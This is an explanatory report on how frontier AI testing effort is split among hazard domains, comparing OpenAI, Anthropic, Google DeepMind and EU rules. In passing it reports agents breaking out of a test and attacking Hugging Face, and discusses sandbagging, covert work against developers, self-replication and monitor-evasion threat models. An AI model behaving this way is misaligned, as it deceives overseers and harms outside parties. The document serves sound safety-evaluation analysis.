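# How AI testing effort is divided among hazard domains

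## What testing effort is and which hazard domains compete for it

Companies that build the most capable AI models, government institutes and independent research groups test new models for the ability to cause severe harm. These tests, called evaluations, are structured checks of what a model can do, or tends to do, that inform a decision about it. Testing effort is the staff time, outside experts' time, money, compute and model access that evaluations use. Testers organise the work by hazard domain, a class of harm that they test for as a unit. Four domains recur: biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control (a state in which people cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system) and harmful manipulation (the use of AI to distort people's beliefs or behaviour strategically, as in influence operations).

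In July 2025 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, tested GPT-5 before OpenAI released it. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen's compilation of statements from developers and evaluators, reports that METR got access four weeks before the launch and worked for three weeks. An AI model did the research for the compilation and miclchen spot-checked it, so its figures are useful leads but not firm evidence. METR spent the time on what its *Progress Report* (2025) calls catastrophic loss of control, rather than on whether GPT-5 would help someone grow a pathogen, break into a network or run a propaganda campaign. It stated that it had not assessed misuse, weapons capabilities or persuasion. Within loss of control, it also left out alignment, meaning whether the model reliably pursues what its developers intend.

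METR specialises in this domain, so the choice was probably easy. Other groups handle biology. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had eight days with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to miclchen's list. A good part of the division of effort is decided by which organisations exist and what their people know, before anyone draws up a test plan.

### From a class of harm to something measurable

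"Biological weapons" is too broad a category to test, so testers start from a threat model, which describes the causal path from a model's capability to a specific harm, including who acts and what they need. From it they derive a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires more safeguards or more testing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains both. It is the company's frontier safety framework, the published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Its biological and chemical threat model describes a "novice" with a basic technical background who carries out an attack with a known agent. A model reaches the "High" threshold when it gives that novice meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could give. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules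 after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI is revising the policy, so these wordings may change.

The comparison with 2021 is meant to isolate marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. The result depends heavily on the baseline. A 2021 baseline attributes to a new model even the help that any current chatbot would give. If testers instead compare the model with chatbots already on the market, it may add almost no risk, and they could reasonably move on to another domain. OpenAI allows for both comparisons. It sets its biological threshold against 2021, but reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and stays more protective than the competitor.

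The borders between domains also depend partly on how companies write their documents. In 2025 OpenAI split its Model Autonomy category into self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication. It keeps biological and chemical weapons in one category and uses biological tests for both, reasoning that biological threats are potentially more severe. A second document, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, uses a different list: cyber offence, CBRN risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Counting the domains a company tests therefore means counting these headings, which can change even if the tests stay the same.

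### Whether, how deeply and when

Saying that a developer "tests for" manipulation runs together three decisions, each of which can go a different way.

An organization first decides whether to test a domain at all. OpenAI sorts capabilities into Tracked Categories, which it measures at every covered deployment (roughly, every release that might plausibly cross a threshold), and Research Categories, which it studies but does not yet measure each time. It uses five written criteria to decide what to track. In its first year, the British government's AI Security Institute used a looser rule, described in its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It chose the risks with the greatest potential for harm, preferring those where government has special expertise and where others were not already doing the work.

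Testing within a domain varies in depth. Two organisations can truthfully report that they tested a model on biology, even if one asked it two hundred automated questions and the other ran a laboratory study for a summer.

The best time to test a model depends on the hazard domain. Developers' policies commonly provide for evaluations during training, before deployment and after it, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different protections at each stage. A terrorist cannot use a model until outsiders have access to it or someone steals it, so a biological misuse test shortly before release is often enough. A model that acts against its developer's wishes can do so while still inside the company, and METR noted in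 its GPT-5 work that some key threat models can play out before any public launch. A loss-of-control test in the last weeks before release may therefore come too late. There are also reasons to keep testing after release. OpenAI treats any single measurement as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users keep finding better prompts and tools, and the AI Security Institute listed new tools, fine-tuning options and outside research advances as reasons to test a released model again.

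### Cheap tests and expensive ones

OpenAI's framework describes two levels of testing depth. "Scalable Evaluations" are automated tests that measure proxies for a dangerous capability. OpenAI runs them on every covered model and sets in advance the score that would suggest a model has reached a threshold. "Deep Dives" gather further evidence to check what the automated scores seem to show. They can include consultations, laboratory studies, assessments by outside groups, or expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model by hand. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the automated results and decides whether a deep dive is needed, and it may skip one if the scores stay low.

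The AI Security Institute worked out a similar system of tiers, in which a worrying result at one tier triggered testing at the next. The light tier consisted of automated tests across many areas, which took a few days to run, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting. The standard tier added manual work and some red-teaming, which took another one to two weeks. The elevated tier, with full red-teaming and sometimes studies of human users, could take several weeks.

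The time testers get often determines how deeply they test, regardless of the threat model. According to miclchen's list, the institute had eight days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026. Three days is about enough to run the automated tier, but too short for the rest unless the institute has become much faster since it published the durations above. Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models deceive their developers, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments to take too long to develop. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluation methods.

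*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of expensive testing, a randomised trial run in the summer of 2025. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet plus the leading AI models of the time. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions at a biosafety level 2 laboratory, the participants attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, with no human guidance. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance.

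At the average attendance of 37 sessions, that comes to more than 22,000 paid hours of participants' time, in addition to the staff, reagents and building. Even so, the result was imprecise. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few participants succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In an analysis added afterwards, they pooled all the tasks and estimated the benefit of AI help at about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI models also tended to get further through the steps. The null result is therefore weak evidence that the models made no difference. Newer models had also overtaken the ones tested by the time the paper appeared in February 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

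Still, the trial showed something that no automated test could have shown, which is that novices at the bench got much less out of leading models than written benchmarks would suggest. On those benchmarks, the models were outperforming experts at planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. The ladder works only if cheap tests are a fair guide to when the costly ones are worth running. The funder Open Philanthropy asked for research on this relationship in early 2025, and the AI Security Institute called it a key open question. Judging by the trial, the cheap tests seem to have overstated the danger, at least for novices, and that kind of error leads to an unnecessary deep dive. Cheap tests that understate a danger do more damage, because nobody then orders the deep dive that would expose the mistake.

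### Why some domains cost more

Cyber testing is well suited to automation. In the institute's usual format, testers hide a "flag", a piece of text, in a target computer system for the model to find, and a program can score the outcome. Testing takes more effort when testers want realistic, well-defended targets and a sealed network to contain the model. They also need more than one kind of cyber test, because the institute found that models' performance varied greatly across cyber skills.

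Biology questions take little effort to reuse once experts have written them and the grading rules. Finding out whether good answers translate into practical laboratory skill takes much more. A serious test of manipulation needs human participants, because the harm is a change in what people believe or do, and it needs them again when the models change. Nuclear weapons risks are even harder to test. OpenAI holds that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, and it keeps them among its Research Categories.

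Another reason testing for loss of control takes a lot of effort is that testers must assess how a model tends to behave as well as what it can do, and a model may behave differently under test. When it shows less ability than it has, this is called sandbagging. Transcripts from a few days of queries therefore settle little. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to a pilot in which Apollo Research will examine training data, records of internal use and monitoring systems for signs that models work covertly against their developers. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the team is six people for four months, which comes to 24 person-months for one domain at one company.

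### What is scarce, and what can move

Compute is the easiest resource to move between domains, since a cluster that runs cyber tasks today can run biology questions tomorrow. But testing competes with other uses of compute, such as OpenAI's new safety monitoring, whose compute overhead Constantin puts at about 20%. Software can also be shared across domains, and the AI Security Institute built its testing program, Inspect, for all its teams. Money takes longer to move. Open Philanthropy expected to make grants of $0.2 million to $5 million over six months to two years, which is roughly how long it takes to turn a budget into people and equipment.

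Specialists can rarely switch between hazard domains. A virologist cannot take over the search for software flaws, and neither a virologist nor a hacker is much use for designing a persuasion experiment. Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers who together spoke 45 languages, according to its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. When specialists are missing, testers have to find substitutes. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers spent six days on site. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they rated significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier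 AI* (2026) adds that they could not query the model involved.

Access before release is also scarce. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators commonly get days, not weeks, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that access more than a few weeks before launch is rare. Several teams can in principle query the same model at once, so a biology test need not displace a cyber test, but the domains need different kinds of access. Misuse testers want a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, while loss-of-control testers want to examine its internals and training records and talk to the people who built it. Each arrangement takes up the developer's staff time, because staff have to set up safeguards and supervise the evaluators. Charnock and colleagues name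 security and this demand on staff time as the two main obstacles to wider access.

Secure facilities are the hardest resource to transfer between hazard domains, because a biosafety laboratory can't contain a model that can attack networks, and an isolated network can't be used to grow cells. Facilities can also delay all other testing. When OpenAI tightened its isolation of models after the Hugging Face attack, testing slowed for a time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. A manager who decides to shift a tenth of the effort from biology to manipulation can move the compute the same week, but will still have the virologists and the laboratory and will need time to bring in psychologists.

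Such a shift is an improvement if it moves effort toward tests whose results could change a decision that matters. In August 2026, preliminary results left OpenAI unable to rule out that its Astra model had reached the company's highest cyber threshold, and it paused any work on the model where that work did not meet stricter security rules, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. After further evaluations, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, which called for stronger safeguards, as its *Path to Astra* sets out. Less dramatic results can also be useful. When METR examined GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, in late 2025, it found a low-risk step up from GPT-5, and that was useful because the finding could have been different. A test is hard to justify when the developer would release the model with the same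 safeguards whatever the score. Decision theorists use the term "value of information" for the expected gain from learning a result before deciding, compared with deciding without it. Some of the purposes that the AI Security Institute gives for its work, such as advancing the science of evaluation and keeping government informed, help only with later decisions, and an estimate of a test's value should include those.

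## The criteria developers write down

About a dozen AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks since late 2023. These documents are the best public record of why a company tests for biological weapons at every major release but does not do the same for other hazards, such as election interference. They give the company's stated reasons, but an outsider cannot tell whether those reasons led to the choice or came afterwards. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, states in its framework how many hours or how much money each domain receives. The frameworks also contain little about the tests themselves. According to the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, readers have to find out which tests OpenAI runs from its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models.

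Companies also depart from what they have written. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) noted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that xAI released Grok 4 without such a report, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. xAI's draft framework had contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyber, and the final version left them out. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted to smaller lapses after the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, but reading the policy would not have revealed them.

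### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI gives the most explicit rule for choosing domains. It published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, the first revision since December 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). A capability becomes a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI enables a severe harm.
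2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could plausibly kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. Net new: without frontier AI, existing tools (those of 2021, for example) could not produce the outcome at that scale, at that cost or in the hands of that kind of attacker.
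5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI chose the high bar for severity so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. It also notes that some net-new harms will never have happened before, so experience with past releases is an incomplete guide to them. OpenAI's criteria draw on Meta's framework and add that a risk be measurable. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, Meta's four criteria are that a risk be plausible, catastrophic, net new and irreparable.

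Most of a scorecard of domains against criteria can be reconstructed from OpenAI's threat models and its notes on the 2025 changes, though OpenAI has not published one. Biology fits the criteria well. The causal path is that a novice makes a known biological agent with a model's help, and the comparison with 2021 satisfies the "net new" criterion. For severity, OpenAI describes a model that helps an expert create something comparable to the agents American health authorities rank as most dangerous. That could kill millions of people, and society has few safeguards against it, so the harm would also be irremediable. To measure the risk, OpenAI tests models on five stages of making a weapon, which it calls ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release.

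Measurability is the weak point, because the first domain on OpenAI's list may meet this criterion only loosely. In the laboratory trial of summer 2025, novices got much less out of leading models than written benchmarks had suggested, so it is doubtful that such tests "closely track" the potential for harm. OpenAI could not have known this in April.

OpenAI's rule, given in a footnote, is to run biological tests before chemical ones and let the biological results stand for both. The footnote also commits OpenAI to safeguards against both kinds of weapon. Severity is a good reason to test biology first, but it doesn't show that a biology score measures what a model can do with nerve agents, and OpenAI offers no evidence that the two abilities rise together. A model that was much better at chemistry than at biology could cross the chemical threshold without the routine tests detecting it.

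Nuclear weapons easily meet the severity criterion, yet OpenAI moved them, along with radiological weapons, to the Research Categories. One reason is that secrecy around weapons development makes the domain fail the measurability criterion. OpenAI also cites physical obstacles such as fissile material, specialised equipment and ballistics. These are a separate reason, because they suggest that a model's advice would remove only a small part of what stops an attacker. OpenAI doesn't say which reason was decisive. It still tests whether its models refuse dangerous questions about weapons, but it does not measure at every covered deployment how much a model could help if it didn't refuse.

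Autonomous replication is the ability of a model to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources. OpenAI placed it among the Research Categories because it judged the threat model too immature for the scrutiny that Tracked Categories get. The definition may keep the threat model immature, because it covers only severe harm that a model causes without using abilities from a Tracked Category. A model that hacked banks to pay for its own computers, for example, would probably count as a cyber risk instead. It is hard to describe a convincing way for a model to do damage on the scale of thousands of deaths by other illegal means.

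OpenAI made AI self-improvement, which it had previously grouped with replication, a Tracked Category. It called the risk plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. The danger is a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in what models can do, with consequences that OpenAI describes as hard to predict. This account of severe harm is less precise than the one for biology, and a sceptic could fairly ask why self-improvement qualified when replication did not. Part of the answer seems to be that OpenAI had separate tests for self-improvement, which it gives as one of its reasons for splitting the old category.

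### Persuasion leaves and returns

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion, a category in its earlier framework, and did not move it to the Research Categories. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as technical standards that show where an image or a video came from. It also stated that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", because the framework covers only severe harm as OpenAI defines it. It did not assess persuasion against each criterion. Persuasion most likely fails on severity, and a slow loss of trust in elections would also be hard to call "instantaneous". It is less likely to fail on measurability, since researchers can test persuasion on human participants, though at some expense.

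OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the other ways the company would address persuasion: the Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. OpenAI also continued to study how persuasive its models are, but it no longer had a published commitment to measure persuasion before each covered deployment and to hold back a model that crossed a threshold.

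Thirteen months later, OpenAI brought persuasion back under the name harmful manipulation, one of four risk categories in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company published the framework on 28 May 2026 to meet California's frontier AI law and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework sets out three tiers of capability each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, with examples of what a model at each tier can do, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" because manipulation is new as an area of systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. However, the company already had a persuasion category in 2023. OpenAI currently estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three categories, and is at an early stage of working out how to assess manipulation.

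OpenAI also argues that measures such as monitoring after release may suit manipulation better than tests before release. This argument has some merit because the damage an influence operation does depends on who runs it, how many accounts it controls and whether anyone believes it, and a laboratory experiment captures little of that. Monitoring also shows what people do with a model. However, it finds misuse only after the misuse has begun, which is too late to inform the decision to release, and a company can monitor only its own services. If a new model were much more persuasive than the last one, OpenAI would want to know before releasing it, if only to decide how many investigators to hire.

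The two OpenAI documents set very different thresholds for harm. The Preparedness Framework covers harms starting at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident.

The much lower bar does not seem to bring in milder capabilities, since the upper two tiers for CBRN repeat the older framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word, and the cyber tiers stay very close to them. Manipulation probably returned because the EU's Code of Practice names harmful manipulation as a risk that signatories must always consider. The lower bar does not explain its return, because the harms of manipulation rarely come from a single incident. OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness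 Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and manipulation remains outside that framework.

### What other developers include

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025), published two months after OpenAI's revision, describes four features of the risks for which such frameworks are most useful. First, the model creates heightened marginal risk, so it is more effective than a search engine. Second, the harm could be severe and large in scale, for example tens of billions of dollars of damage. Third, there is a credible path to the harm, even if the event is unlikely. Fourth, the effects could be instantaneous or irreversible. These features correspond to four of OpenAI's criteria, but the Forum has no counterpart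 to "measurable".

The Forum found consensus emerging on three domains: CBRN, advanced cyber threats, and advanced autonomous behaviour, which covers both models that act against human intentions and models that rapidly improve themselves. Every member's framework included at least two of them. The Forum included autonomous behaviour even though it says these risks "lack established assessment frameworks". Manipulation is not on the list. The Forum says that governments generally acknowledge the risks these frameworks cover, while cultural differences may shape how people see other AI risks. It does not apply this to manipulation, but political persuasion is an obvious example of a risk that cultures may see differently.

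Anthropic's list has changed more than OpenAI's. Its first policy, in 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication. In October 2024 Anthropic changed that threshold to a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing, because it had concluded that replication at the level it first considered did not call for its stronger safeguards. Anthropic also added a threshold in that revision for AI systems that can greatly speed up AI research. The blog post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* says that cyber operations "require significant investigation". According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, by May 2025 Anthropic treated CBRN weapons and autonomous AI research as the two most pressing risks and cyber operations as an emerging one. Anthropic had consulted experts about persuasion and concluded that it was not yet well enough understood to include.

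Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The policy has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for people with basic technical training who make known weapons and one for well-funded teams that develop new ones. The third concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, where a system with wide access could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The fourth concerns the automation of research in important fields. The policy has no threshold for cyber, nuclear weapons or persuasion.

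Anthropic does not explain these absences in the policy, though it refers readers to a separate post for the thinking behind the rewrite. It says only that it wants to concentrate on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that its usage rules and societal impacts research deal with other concerns. Under the policy, Anthropic must also set out its criteria for choosing threat models in its Risk Reports, published every three to six months. Cyber's absence from the table means that no cyber test result triggers anything under this policy, but Anthropic may still run cyber tests.

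The rewrite also changed the purpose of thresholds. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to follow the recommendations if competitors do not. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that, on balance, being honest about such constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company would not honour.

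Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, is broader. It covers three kinds of misuse (CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation), machine-learning research and, on an exploratory basis, misalignment. This version included manipulation five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and three months after the Forum left manipulation off its consensus list. Google DeepMind says it chose these areas based on "early research" that identified them as most likely to lead to severe harm. The Future of Life Institute found no formal method behind the selection, and the framework explains the choice in less detail than OpenAI's does.

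| Domain | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0, September 2025, as summarised by the Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Three tiers | Two thresholds | Included |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research | Under study | No threshold | Included |
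| Cyberattack | Tracked | Three tiers | No threshold | Included |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Part of loss of control | Threshold | Included |
| Misalignment and autonomy | Research | Three tiers, exploratory | Threshold | Exploratory |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Outside the framework | Listed, no tiers | No threshold | Included |

Every company in the table includes biological weapons and automated AI research, but they disagree about manipulation. In 2025, OpenAI said the harm did not fit its criteria, Anthropic said nobody understood the capability well enough, and Google DeepMind said it was among the most likely sources of severe harm. Since all three were judging the same technology in the same year, at least some of the disagreement must come from how each company defines severe harm and how much evidence it wants before it acts.

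### Does "measurable" favour what is easy to measure?

A company that includes only measurable risks in routine testing may end up testing whatever it already knows how to test. This effect could also reinforce itself. A routinely tested domain gets funding for better tests, trained staff, and scores that managers can compare across models. A domain without good tests gets none of these and falls further behind with each release.

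Some of what developers have written supports the worry. OpenAI's 2025 announcement describes the Tracked Categories as areas "where we have mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". OpenAI's provisions for independent capability testing and for publishing capability results also refer to these categories, so the choice of categories affects outsiders too. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but for now the company tests only AI research, partly because that is "more tractable to assess" and partly because faster AI research could bring on all the other threats sooner. Cohere, which develops AI models for businesses, excludes nuclear, radiological and self-replication risks because it considers studies of them "limited in their methodological maturity".

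Ease of testing does not explain other choices. Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for cyber, the easiest of the main domains to test automatically, but has one for misalignment, which is among the hardest. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its newest models had crossed its threshold for AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it liked. It responded by doing more work on the domain, writing separate reports on the risk of sabotage. Google DeepMind included manipulation, though testing it requires human participants. OpenAI put biology at the top of its list, though realistic biology tests are slow and expensive.

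The Forum used nearly the same criteria as OpenAI, but without "measurable", and its three domains are close to OpenAI's three Tracked Categories. OpenAI leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons and narrows autonomous behaviour to self-improvement, and in both cases its stated reasons include the immaturity of the tests or the threat model. The comparison is imperfect because the Forum was surveying its own members, including OpenAI. But it suggests that severity and a credible path to harm determine most of the list, and that measurability decides the borderline cases, which include a large part of loss of control.

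There is also a good case for the criterion. A test that does not track the danger wastes effort, and a low score on it can reassure people who ought to be worried. Requiring such a test before every release would make this worse. Anthropic similarly lengthened the interval between full assessments from the three months in its first policy to six, after finding that the schedule pushed teams to run tests often when they could have been improving them. Measurability is therefore a reasonable condition for running a test at every release, but a poor guide to where a company should spend money on developing new tests. If anything, that funding should favor severe risks that nobody can measure, because research has the most to add there.

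OpenAI says it uses its Research Categories for this second job. For each category, it commits to developing threat models, investing in better measurement and sharing summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews and decides whether there is enough evidence to recommend a change. The potential response OpenAI lists for autonomous replication is to convert it into a Tracked Category.

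The structure is sound, but the commitments are weak. OpenAI attaches no deadline, budget or staffing to any Research Category, and "periodically" could mean every month or every three years. Several of the categories are not meant to mature. OpenAI watches sandbagging and the undermining of safeguards mainly because they could compromise its tests or protections in other domains, so they have no obvious route to becoming Tracked Categories. OpenAI did not make persuasion a Research Category, though that would have been the natural place for it if OpenAI had thought the problem was a lack of good tests.

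Work on the harder domains can also depend on scores in the easier ones. Cyber is the only Tracked Category where reaching the High threshold requires safeguards against a misaligned model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses concern about this feature. OpenAI reasons that a model able to break out of its monitoring could undermine every other protection. The link is sensible, but it means an error in the cyber tests would also delay the work on misalignment.

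OpenAI's practice has since gone beyond the document. In November 2026 the company reported that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and that it measures how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. It also has its strongest models try to escape their test environments. Much of this work falls under the Research Categories, so those topics did mature. But OpenAI dates the stronger measures to the Hugging Face attack in July and has not credited the periodic reviews.

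The framework was slower to change. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached a Critical threshold. But when OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber, it still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by then, and much of the document dates back to 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

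### How well companies justify their lists

The most detailed outside assessment comes from SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored each area first, and two more checked every score for consistency. Companies received between 0% and 100% on each criterion, and overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

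Risk identification, one of the four areas assessed, covers how a company classifies known risks, looks for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm. The median score was 16%. OpenAI scored highest with 32%, followed by Anthropic with 26%, Meta with 23%, and Google DeepMind and xAI with 22% each. Microsoft, Naver and Cohere each scored 7%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve companies would have scored 47%, so companies could write better documents without new research.

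Nine of the twelve companies monitor between two and four domains, and most do not explain why they chose those and left out others. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Abu Dhabi technology company G42 scored above 10% for justifying exclusions. None of the twelve publishes a probability or severity score for the risks it has identified, so readers cannot check whether a company's order of priorities follows from its own estimates, or whether it has made any. Stelling and colleagues also fault OpenAI for stating criteria without explaining why the excluded categories fail them. This criticism is fair for persuasion but too harsh for nuclear weapons, where OpenAI gives its reasons at some length.

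Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure documents, so a company with careful habits and a short policy will score badly, while one that promises much and delivers little will score well. They check whether a framework contains a process, not how good the process is, and they accept that reasonable people could score some passages differently. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third overall. The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, so a low percentage shows how far a framework is from the practice of older industries, not whether it passes or fails. Anthropic's scores are out of date because they refer to its May 2025 policy.

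A company can score higher for classifying known risks by using more detailed headings, without adding tests, which matters when the ratings are used to compare effort across domains. OpenAI received 63%, the highest score on this criterion, partly because it divides autonomy into "tracked subcategories" such as sandbagging and autonomous replication. OpenAI classes these as Research Categories, which it has not committed to measuring at every covered deployment. Google DeepMind scored 43%, although it was the only company to cover all four domains that Stelling and colleagues looked for.

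Scores were lowest for finding risks that no one has listed yet. No company got more than 10%, and Stelling and colleagues conclude that none commits to a process for discovering new domains. The Future of Life Institute, whose comparison describes the frameworks on this point without grading them, reads Meta's more generously, reporting that Meta holds workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes and designs new assessments when it finds any. The two readings probably differ because SaferAI was looking for open-ended red-teaming, in which testers explore a model without deciding beforehand what to look for. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers also study how people use released models and consult experts from fields outside the current domains.

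## What laws require and what governments pay to test

OpenAI could drop persuasion from its framework in April 2025 because it alone decided what the framework covered. Public bodies have since written their own lists of risks. The European Union requires developers who sign its Code of Practice to assess four risks, and California defines the catastrophes that its largest developers must plan for. Neither sets how much work each domain should get. Government spending is better evidence of that. The reported sums for one European Commission tender, worth about €9 million, can be compared by domain.

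### The four risks in the EU's Code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry systemic risk. It presumes a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Companies can meet these duties by signing the voluntary Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted its safety chapter over nine months, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The chairs of the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

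The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must assess, whatever the company's own criteria would suggest:

- **CBRN:** enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to obtain or much more destructive.
- **Loss of control:** the possible causes include misalignment, deception, self-replication, and a model that creates or improves AI systems on its own.
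- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling persuasion, deception or personalised targeting aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

These four headings cover more than most developers' routine tests. Nuclear weapons and autonomous replication are only Research Categories at OpenAI, but the Code places both within risks that signatories must assess before putting a model on the market. The CBRN heading also covers accidents as well as deliberate harm.

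For each risk, a signatory writes scenarios of how the harm could occur, gathers outside information such as past incidents, tests the model, and estimates how probable and how severe the harm is. It must also define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. A signatory may use other criteria for a risk outside the four if tiers do not suit it, but must use tiers for the four themselves. OpenAI's governance framework has no tiers for manipulation, so it seems to fall short of the Code on this point.

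OpenAI made measurability a condition for tracking a domain, whereas the Code already lists manipulation, so companies have to find a way to measure it. This gives them a reason to pay for tests that they might otherwise have waited for someone else to invent. It could also lead them to adopt a poor measure because they need one by the release date.

### How signatories must look for other risks

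Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four. They start from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, public mental health, discrimination, the environment, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. Companies must take into account relevant information from the EU's AI Office, as well as serious incidents and near misses, including those involving similar models. A serious incident involving one company's model should therefore affect the risks its competitors list.

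Next, the company examines the nature and possible sources of each candidate risk. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale. Six other characteristics, such as speed, irreversibility, and the ability of a few people to cause disproportionate damage, strengthen the case for selecting a risk but are not required. The Code lists 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies and 13 features of a model or its surroundings as possible sources.

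The first essential characteristic probably excludes many risks. Suppose a company is considering harm to users' mental health from long chatbot conversations. The harm could reach millions of people, and the Code lists public mental health as an example. But chatbots well behind the frontier can also hold long conversations, so the company could argue that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities and leave it out. A regulator could reply that more capable models are more engaging and more trusted. The Code does not specify which view is correct, and the company makes the first judgement.

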